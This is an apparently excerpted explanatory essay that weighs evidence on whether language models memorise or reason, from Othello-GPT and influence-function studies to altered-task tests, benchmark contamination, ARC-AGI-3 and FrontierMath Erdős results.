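If a model uses different parts of its parameters to recite passages and to solve problems, it should be possible to remove one ability and keep the other. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this on OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

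Merullo and colleagues considered coordinated changes to many parameters at once, called directions, and estimated the curvature of each, meaning how sharply the model's error rises when its parameters move in that direction. A memorised passage can be very sensitive to a direction that hardly matters for anything else. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in a thousand and 0 for the others, its average is only 0.1, whereas a direction with a curvature of 2 for all thousand passages has an average of 2. Directions with a low average are therefore more likely than those with a high average to serve individual passages rather than many texts. The researchers removed the low-average directions from parts of three layers, without specifying which passages the model should forget.

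The table gives percentage scores before and after the removal. The first two rows show how often the model exactly continued texts it was known to have memorised.

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74 |
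| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
| Facts with a source text supplied (TriviaQA) | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95 |
| True-or-false logic (Boolean expressions) | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |

Recitation almost disappeared, but the model could still answer from a supplied text and reason about logical expressions. Its recall of facts suffered less than recitation but more than those two abilities, and the effect depended on how common the facts were. The model named countries' largest cities about as well as before, but its accuracy on companies' chief executives, among the rarest facts tested, fell by 78 per cent.

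The edit impaired arithmetic more than factual recall. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote exactly the same steps as the original but got the last calculation wrong, giving the sum of 20, 80 and 160 as 220 instead of 260.

The removal also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but this general damage does not explain the losses. Another method, which uses a list of memorised passages to learn which parameters to switch off, made general prediction a little worse still, yet the model still scored 61.0 per cent on the school mathematics and 77.9 per cent on PopQA. This method was much less successful with memorised text outside its list, and the model could still recite 60 per cent of the quotations.

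The model may have lost arithmetic because it had memorised many sums, or because it added with precise machinery that most texts don't require. For example, the table-like feature for 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku is part of a reusable procedure, but it is useless for the great majority of sentences. Merullo and colleagues say they cannot tell these explanations apart. They also don't claim to have erased the memorised passages for good, since such material tends to resurface after further training.

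### The board inside Othello-GPT

Arithmetic problems contain everything needed to solve them, but much of language describes situations only indirectly. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello to test whether a model trained only on sequences of moves also represents the state of the board.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs across the board, which depend on every earlier move. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. They represented each game only as a list of squares and did not give the model a board or the rules.

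In new games, the model's top choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check that it had not memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. In the excluded games, this copy's top choice was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time. A lookup table of move sequences would have had no matching openings for these games. Different sequences can lead to the same board, so some positions may have been familiar, but the model would have had to identify them from unfamiliar lists of moves.

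Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the board from the model's activations. The best probes were wrong about the state of a square only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for probes trained on an untrained model's activations. The researchers also edited the activations so that the probe's output showed one disc in the opposite colour. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even though the list of moves was the same. Millière and Buckner take this to confirm that the model's representation of the board affects its predictions.

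Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, had error rates above 20 per cent when trained to identify discs as black or white. This suggested that the model stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes work with those categories, and adding or subtracting a vector is enough to change a disc in the model's representation of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same kind of representation even in a model with one layer.

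Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello experiment with seven kinds of language model and found similar board features in all of them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Othello-GPT as compelling evidence that a model can update an internal picture as a situation changes.

How the model works out the board is less settled. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating its board and then using it to find legal moves. But Nikankin and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by jylin, JackS, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, which concluded that the model relies on many separate heuristics. The 2023 work on linear representations also found hints that the model might use several circuits near the end of a game.

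The two descriptions are compatible. A model could keep an accurate map of the board by applying hundreds of narrow heuristics, each for one arrangement of discs along one line, and the map would still determine its next move. Testing the model on arrangements that none of the heuristics cover would distinguish them from a general rule, but few such arrangements may be left after training on 20 million random games.

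Othello also suits this kind of learning unusually well because its board is small, its rules are exact, and tracking the discs improves a model's predictions on nearly every move. The experiment shows that next-token training can produce a representation of something the text never shows, but a chatbot's training text gives it much patchier information about most situations.

### Estimating the influence of a document

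The clearest way to learn whether an answer depends on a particular training document would be to remove the document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. With millions of documents, nobody can afford to do this. Influence functions estimate the result instead. They ask how the model's parameters would shift if one document counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change the probability of the answer:

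influence of x = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here L(x) is the model's error on document x, and f is the logarithm of the probability the model gives its answer. The gradients ∇L(x) and ∇f list how L(x) and f change with each parameter. The matrix H describes how the error over the whole training set curves as the parameters change, which determines how far they would move. An influence of 1 means that the document multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7.

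H has an entry for every pair of parameters, which makes it far too large to compute for a large model, so researchers approximate it with a method related to the one Merullo and colleagues used to measure curvature.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied this to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each response. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line and solving simple equations, and the models wrote out their steps.

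To check the method, the researchers ranked the documents used in further training of a 7-billion-parameter model by influence, removed the most influential ones and retrained it. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

### Documents behind facts and documents behind methods

Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent for the smaller model and zero for the larger.

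This contrast is weaker than it looks, because a document is less likely to contain the answer to an arbitrary calculation than the height of Mount Everest. The researchers therefore searched part of the collection for answers in documents that had not ranked high. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents containing answers to individual steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but they found a full answer for only one question. For the slope and equation questions, they found answers to just three steps. So the documents contained many arithmetic steps that the models did not seem to rely on, but too few steps from the other two tasks to test retrieval well there.

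The kinds of documents that did rank high are more telling. To find the slope of a line through two points, one divides the difference in height by the horizontal distance:

slope = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

Documents that gave the method for finding a slope, as a formula or in code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and for all 20 of the larger model's. One was a short program for finding the equation of a line. It contained none of the answers, but a model that had learned the method from it could use that method to answer all of the questions.

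A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for others with different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such correlation, and the model drew on mostly separate documents for each. The researchers also tried questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no calculation, and mostly found no correlation, so similar wording is not the main explanation. Some of the correlation did seem to come from how the steps were laid out.

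Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts, after adjusting for the length and predictability of the responses. In the larger model, however, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may memorise a fact only after training on it many times, which would spread the influence on factual answers over more documents, but they allow that the result may be noise.

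The 5 million documents contain about 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training data. The models might have relied on rare documents outside this sample, perhaps ones containing the exact calculations. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and point out that the documents they found were plainly relevant. Their estimates also ignore the attention layers and the further training that taught the models to follow instructions. They accept that a model may retrieve a solution when a test question appears often enough in its training data.

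Even so, a store of worked answers would not easily explain the pattern. It fits Cunningham's behavioural claim better, since all three tasks are common in textbooks and the models may have learned a method for each from many examples. Because the researchers chose tasks the models could already do well, the results are weak evidence of how the models handle rare ones. The language models in all these studies also date from 2024 or earlier, and larger models trained since may work differently.

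*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tested the value of procedures by training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, code or mathematics. This first stage taught the models to manipulate symbols but gave them no facts about the world. It improved what they learned afterwards, including in the larger models tested. A store of answers would gain nothing from data that contains no answers, so the models must have carried over something more general.

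## Tests that alter or recombine familiar tasks

Researchers can also test for stored answers without examining a model's insides. They take a task the model does well, change something that makes no difference to the skill, and measure how far the score falls. They may change only the surface of a question, such as its names and numbers, or they may change a rule, as in Cunningham's chmess. If the new version is no harder, the score should fall only a little for a model with a general method but a lot for one that relies on stored examples.

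The best-known tests of this kind used models from 2023 and 2024. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the scores don't measure how well current models would do.

### Addition in base nine

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, compared eleven familiar tasks with versions that follow a different rule. One task was to add two two-digit numbers, and the altered versions used number bases other than ten. In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when its total reaches nine instead of ten. To add 35 and 47 in base nine:

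1. The right-hand column gives 5 + 7, which is twelve, or one nine and three left over. Write 3 and carry 1.
2. The left-hand column gives 3 + 4 + 1, which is eight. Write 8.

The answer is 83, whereas in base ten it would be 82. Anyone who adds column by column needs to change only when they carry.

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent. The last column is for prompts that included 16 worked examples.

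| Base | Asked directly | Asked to think step by step | Step by step, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 mostly interpreted base nine correctly. When Wu and colleagues checked this by asking it which number comes after a given one, it was right 90 per cent of the time. The three other models they tested scored between 47.5 and 77 per cent, so their failures at addition may partly come from misinterpreting the rule.

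A store of base-ten sums could not have produced the last column. The answer has the same digits in both bases when the sum needs no carry in base nine, which is true of only about a quarter of two-digit sums. GPT-4 might have stored base-nine sums as well. There are only 5,184 of them with two-digit numbers, so the counting argument does not rule this out, and Wu and colleagues accept that they cannot know how rare an altered task was in the training data. But 16 worked examples raised GPT-4's score from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent, although they contain the answers to only 16 sums. That improvement is easier to explain if the examples helped GPT-4 apply a method.

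GPT-4 added more accurately in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers often use, than in bases nine and eleven. If it had been adjusting base-ten sums to a nearby base, nine and eleven should have been the easiest. How common a base was therefore mattered more than how close it was to ten, as Cunningham's draft would predict. Closeness mattered more when GPT-4 had to find chords on a retuned guitar. Its accuracy generally fell as the tuning moved away from the standard one, although it did best on a popular alternative tuning.

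The drop varied widely between tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at working out a program's result fell from 73.5 to 24.8 per cent in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy at identifying the subject and verb of English sentences fell only from 76 per cent to between 66 and 70 when the sentences had a different word order.

Some of these drops may occur because the altered tasks are harder. Wu and colleagues tried to keep the two versions equally hard, but they note that sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average. Similarly, a musician asked to name a note of a famous tune in an unusual key may take an extra step, recalling the note in the usual key and then converting it.

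Results on longer numbers are also hard to interpret. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy when working step by step fell from 98.2 to 83.4 per cent in base ten and from 38.6 to 14.6 per cent in base nine. Wu and colleagues take the slower decline in base ten as a sign of memorisation. But GPT-4 would show a similar pattern if it followed a procedure that it carried out less reliably in base nine. With a 62 per cent chance of getting each column right, it would score 38 per cent on two columns and 15 per cent on four. The fit is only rough, because it would score 24 per cent on three columns, where GPT-4 actually scored 32.2.

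### Likely and unlikely answers

A test can also keep the rule fixed and vary how probable the right answer is as text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict web text would favour probable text even on tasks with only one right answer. They therefore predicted that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would be more accurate when that answer was a likely string of words.

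"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on tasks that included decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. When reversing a list of words, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53 per cent if it was not.

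How common the cipher was also mattered. The cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places appears in web text over 100 times as often as the one that shifts by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but it decoded the same sentence from the 12-place cipher as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

One way to picture the effect is that the model weighs how well each candidate word fits the cipher against how likely the word is in that place:

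weight of a word = fit to the cipher × probability in context

Suppose a model is deciphering a message, and the letters favour the right word by 20 to 1, but a wrong word is 100 times as likely in that sentence. Combining the two favours the wrong word by 5 to 1. Taking the likelihood of the word into account helps when the input is unreliable, as when a person reads smudged handwriting, but it causes errors in a task where every letter counts. A store of enciphered messages would not produce this pattern, because it would have no entry for most new messages, even those with ordinary answers. The result fits a model that can partly carry out the procedure and relies on familiar text when it can't do so reliably.

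In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave the preview some of the same tasks. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. Both figures were much higher than GPT-4's, but accuracy still varied with the probability of the answer.

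Training for reasoning made o1 much better than earlier models at rare versions of tasks, but it did not remove the effect of rarity. The model scored 100 per cent when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent when using the second letters, though the second version took far more reasoning tokens. Scores this close to the maximum could hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made the task of sorting words harder by using only words that begin with "i". The model was then substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

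### School mathematics with new details

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 new questions that needed the same steps as the originals.

They also wrote harder versions with one or two extra conditions. In one question, a 60-minute call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. The hardest version adds a cheaper rate after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills, which lowers the total to $18. Each question in a final set contained a remark that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the 25 models. Phi-3-mini and Gemma 2 9B are small open models.

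| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most of the models scored lower on questions with new names and numbers, and new numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions were in the training data. But the drops are small, and a score of 90 per cent on only 100 original questions has a typical random error of about 3 points. In 2025 Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued that the drops are not significant under a more suitable statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that this follows from her group's assumptions. GPT-4o's score hardly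 changed, so stored answers to the original questions cannot explain its success.

The irrelevant remarks caused much larger drops in accuracy. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and a small Llama model subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained mostly problems in which every detail matters, so models learned to turn each detail into an operation. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the remark did not generally help.

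Some remarks in the set are not clearly irrelevant. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The expected answer is $60, the difference in price for everything bought. Both o1 models answered $39, the difference for the food left after the donation. A careful pupil might do the same, since people do not usually put a condition in a question unless it matters. This defence applies much less to the kiwi question. The overall scores do not show how many of the errors came from questions like the one about the loaves.

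Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data rather than reason logically. This is plausible for the smaller models, whose scores also fell by half or more on problems with two extra conditions. It fits o1-preview less well, since its accuracy stayed between 92 and 96 per cent on every test except the one that added irrelevant remarks.

### Contamination

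If test questions or their answers are in a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering them. Suppose it has seen a share c of the questions and scores s on those and t on the rest. Its overall score is then

c × s + (1 − c) × t

If a model has already seen 30 per cent of a test's questions and gets 95 per cent of those right, but would get only 60 per cent of unseen questions right, it scores 70.5 per cent overall. The lookup-table account explains the 10.5 points above 60, but a reader cannot identify those points from the total score alone.

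Contamination still affects recent models. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024 and which became a standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 bugs reported in open-source programs. The model receives a bug report and the unfixed program, and passes if its fix makes the program pass tests the model was not shown. But the real fixes are public, and many developers train models on the repositories that contain them.

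OpenAI's audit *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) looked for signs that models remembered the repairs. The researchers had GPT-5 question three models from late 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem, varying its approach over up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem's text for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases.

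OpenAI also found that the tests were often unfair. Its engineers examined 138 problems, or 27.6 per cent of the benchmark, that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently. At least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark, had serious flaws. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem didn't mention, and others checked for fixes to additional faults. OpenAI chose the 138 because o3 struggled with them, so the rate of flaws in the rest may be quite different.

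A memorised repair is especially useful on a flawed problem because it can supply details the problem leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem did not specify. Its written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the program had introduced this setting, and GPT-5.2 added it.

The audit does not quantify how much contamination raises a model's score. A model can also remember some repairs and work out others, so the finding does not show that every success is recall. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it, and stopped reporting scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

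### Counting combinations of skills

Altered questions reduce the risk of contamination, but each still resembles an original question. Another approach is to combine familiar tasks in so many possible ways that no training set could contain more than a small share of the combinations.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect models to handle such combinations. They assume that each piece of text draws on a random set of basic skills, such as using a metaphor or understanding cause and effect. If a larger model predicts text better, it must have improved on these pieces and therefore on the skills they combine. Under their assumptions, models become competent at combinations at about the same scale as at single skills, and a model ten times larger can combine roughly twice as many skills with the same proficiency.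 With 1,000 skills there are about 8 × 10^12 sets of five, so a model could not have seen most of the sets it learns to handle. The theory takes as given that larger models predict text better, and it does not explain what mechanism combines the skills.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, turned this idea into a test. They listed 101 language skills that appear in Wikipedia and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. A program picks a topic and k skills at random, and the model must write a short passage on the topic that uses all k skills. Asked for a passage on duelling that used a metaphor, some everyday physics, a statistical argument and a self-serving bias, GPT-4 wrote as a duellist who calls the fight a "dance with steel" and his victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground", and says that only uneven ground could make him lose.

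The passage must use k skills in at most k − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence has to use two or more skills. A system that found one stored sentence for each skill and joined those sentences would exceed the limit.

With five skills there are about 79 million possible sets, or 7.9 billion combinations once the topic is included. To estimate how many of these a model might have seen, Yu and colleagues first removed 17 common skills. They then estimated that an average remaining skill appears in at most 1.44 per cent of sentence-length pieces of text, that an average topic appears in at most 0.22 per cent, and that the training data contain at most 5 × 10^10 pieces. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of times a given combination appears is at most

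0.0144^k × 0.0022 × 5 × 10^10

At most about 7 per cent of the five-skill combinations and 0.1 per cent of the six-skill ones should have appeared in the training data.

The strictest version of the test left out the common skills and gave no credit for a skill named in the passage. In this version, GPT-4 got full marks on 12 per cent of the five-skill combinations and 8 per cent of the six-skill ones. Even if it had seen 7 per cent of the five-skill combinations and succeeded on all of them, the other 5 percentage points, about two fifths of its successes, would have been on new combinations. Nearly all its six-skill successes must have been on new combinations. No other model did well enough for this argument to apply. GPT-3.5, for example, never got full marks on combinations of four or five skills in this version.

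These percentages are based on few passages. Yu and colleagues tested 100 combinations for each number of skills. If they calculated the strict scores by dropping combinations that included a common skill, as their description suggests, about 39 would remain for five skills and 32 for six. GPT-4 would then have succeeded on about five of the 39 and three of the 32. A combination counted as a success if any of three attempts got full marks, so the success rate for single attempts was probably lower.

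The size of the training set is another uncertainty. Yu and colleagues based their estimates on RedPajama, a public collection of text, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. If GPT-4 was trained on ten times as much text, the limit for five skills would rise to 70 per cent and the argument would fail in that case. The limit for six skills would rise only to 1 per cent, still well below GPT-4's 8 per cent.

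The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs of skills. Suppose one piece of text in 10,000 came from a kind of writing, such as clever debate, in which every skill was 20 times as common. Pairs would then be only about 4 per cent more frequent, which a check could easily miss, but sets of six skills would be more than 6,000 times as frequent. The expected number of appearances would be about six instead of 0.001. Nobody knows whether web text is so uneven, so the count makes it likely but not certain that GPT-4 combined skills in new ways.

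GPT-4 marked its own work, which raises further doubt about the results, but its success does not depend on lenient self-marking. Yu and colleagues also used Llama 2 as a grader. Although Llama 2 favoured models from its own family, it gave GPT-4 full marks on 63 per cent of five-skill combinations in the ordinary version of the test, compared with 36 per cent from GPT-4 itself. Human marks were not a firm standard either, because five researchers who marked a sample disagreed with each other by more than their average differed from GPT-4's marks.

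New combinations of skills are evidence against the view that a model stores whole passages. They are much weaker evidence against Cunningham's behavioural claim, because that claim allows a model to do a rare task if the parts are common, and every skill on the list was familiar. Anyone using the test against that claim would have to argue that fitting six skills into five sentences is itself a rare task.

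### Whether people would do better

A drop in accuracy on an altered task shows that the model's success depended partly on familiarity. People also slow down and make mistakes under unfamiliar rules. A shopkeeper who adds prices all day would probably get many base-nine sums wrong at her usual speed. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the model has no general method, though critics often conclude this.

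Wu and colleagues reply with the hypothesis that people have the competence to adapt, even if they need time to use it, but they did not test any people. Their results partly support a similar defence of GPT-4, since worked examples cut the gap between its scores in base ten and base nine from about 60 points to 11.5. Critics can answer that GPT-4 still needed the examples despite being trained on far more text about number bases than most people will ever read.

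Mirzadeh and colleagues also compare models with people, but they didn't test any people. They say that a school pupil who understood the mathematics would not be confused by a change of names. That is probably true, but their claim about the kiwis and the loaves can't be checked without pupils' scores. Yu and colleagues did try their own test, and averaged more than seven minutes on each four-skill passage.

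Testing Cunningham's prediction about rare tasks also requires scores from people, who should have enough time to work carefully. The score after the change matters as well as the size of the drop. A model that falls from 98 to 60 per cent loses more than one that falls from 40 to 30, but it still gets twice as many of the altered questions right. Stored answers to the original task would explain few of those correct answers.

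## Performance on problems that were not in the training data

An altered question still resembles the original, and someone may have published the altered version too. A stricter test tries to use only problems whose answers were not in the training data. Testers can keep the problems secret, write them after the model's training has ended, or choose problems that nobody has solved. These precautions rule out most memorised answers, but some answers can still end up in the training data.

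### How answers leak

Secret problems stay off the web, so their answers rarely reach ordinary training text. But anyone testing a closed model has to send the questions to the developer's computers, and sometimes the developer already has them. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for FrontierMath, a private set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI owns those questions and has access to the solutions to all but 50, which are held in reserve. This doesn't mean that OpenAI trained a model on them, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

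A problem written after a model was trained may still be a reworded old exercise, and later models can train on its answer once that is published. First Proof, a test from February 2026, used ten research problems whose authors had solved them but kept the solutions encrypted while others tried. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before their authors solved them. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that "nothing in math is totally without precedent," and a model's training data may still have included work closely related to these problems.

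A model can't have memorised the answer to an unsolved problem, but people can be wrong about which problems are unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports, and a searchable store could have found them too.

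People may also have done much of the work on a problem that is still open. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a result on soficity, a property of infinite groups in algebra. The mathematician Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two earlier papers showed people had still been making progress on the question. A model's solution might also draw on unpublished ideas. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas in its solution. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this.

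### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the third set of ARC puzzles, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. In a game called s5i5, for example, the player presses controls at particular coordinates to lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured mechanisms. GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, wrote notes in its own shorthand. One note recorded which coordinates rotated a piece, and another gave a plan to extend piece 8 to length 3, retract piece 10 to 2 and then shorten piece 8 to 1.

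When ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, released the games in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on non-public games with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves, and it accounts for the difference between the two scores. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work.

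The two scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but this explains little of the gap, since Astra scored 98.6 per cent with the Adapter at the setting that produced 62.7 per cent. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score roughly tripled when it kept its reasoning (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8.

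Astra had the same parameters with both harnesses, and so the same stored material about other games. A larger store therefore cannot explain the gap between the two scores. The record of play consists of facts about the current game, which Astra had to obtain by playing, although a defender of the lookup-table account could say that a longer record gives the model more to match against its store.

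This test also has scores from people, which most of the tests on altered tasks lack. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Under Cunningham's theory, people should have the advantage on unfamiliar tasks, so either the theory is wrong here or the games were more familiar to Astra than they look.

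Training on similar games could make the test's games less unfamiliar. Some of them are public, and a developer could build thousands more like them. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did this, but the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent within six months of the release is what one would expect if developers had started training on such games. This training could teach a model to try each control in turn, note what changes, and expect common features such as mazes and guards, but it couldn't teach the model which control rotates a piece in a game it has never seen.

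Practice could therefore explain much of the rise, but only by giving the model a skill that works under new rules, because a stored list of winning moves would be useless in the next game. The behavioural claim would still hold if games of this kind had become common in the training data. Games that differ much more from the public ones would test it better. ARC Prize acknowledges that all its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and does not claim that Astra's score amounts to general intelligence.

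### FrontierMath and its corrected answers

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. The best score on its original 50 problems was about 5 per cent at launch in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. An audit later found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and Epoch AI released a corrected set in June 2026 with 43 problems in Tier 4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on these, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 per cent, or 42 of the 43.

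The corrections offer an unplanned test of memorisation. If a model had memorised the original answer key, it should have lost marks wherever Epoch AI corrected a wrong answer. Digital Applied reports that scores instead rose across the board, which suggests that models had reached some correct answers that the old key marked as wrong. The evidence is limited because Epoch AI also removed 12 problems, and some errors may have been in the questions rather than the answers. It also does not cover Astra, which came out after the correction.

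OpenAI's access to many FrontierMath solutions is a reason to treat its models' scores with caution, but it would not explain the high score of a model from Anthropic. A more basic limitation is that someone already knew the answer to every Tier 4 problem and how to find it.

### Sixty-eight open problems

In September 2026 Epoch AI published the first results of FrontierMath Erdős, a test made up of problems with no known answer. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 unsolved Erdős problems on his website, looking for the most interesting and difficult. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can run software and search a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

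Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. The four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, which brought its total to five and the cost to over $220,000. The table includes both kinds of attempt, but only problems 74 and 126 count towards the official score of 3 per cent.

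| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's successes are better evidence about the lookup-table account than its failures. In August 2026, nobody knew of a proof for any of the 68 problems it solved, so it could not have stored one unless a proof had gone unnoticed in the literature. Its failure on the other 63 doesn't show that it relies on storage, because mathematicians had failed to solve them too.

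Having to write proofs in Lean also lowers the score. An earlier OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

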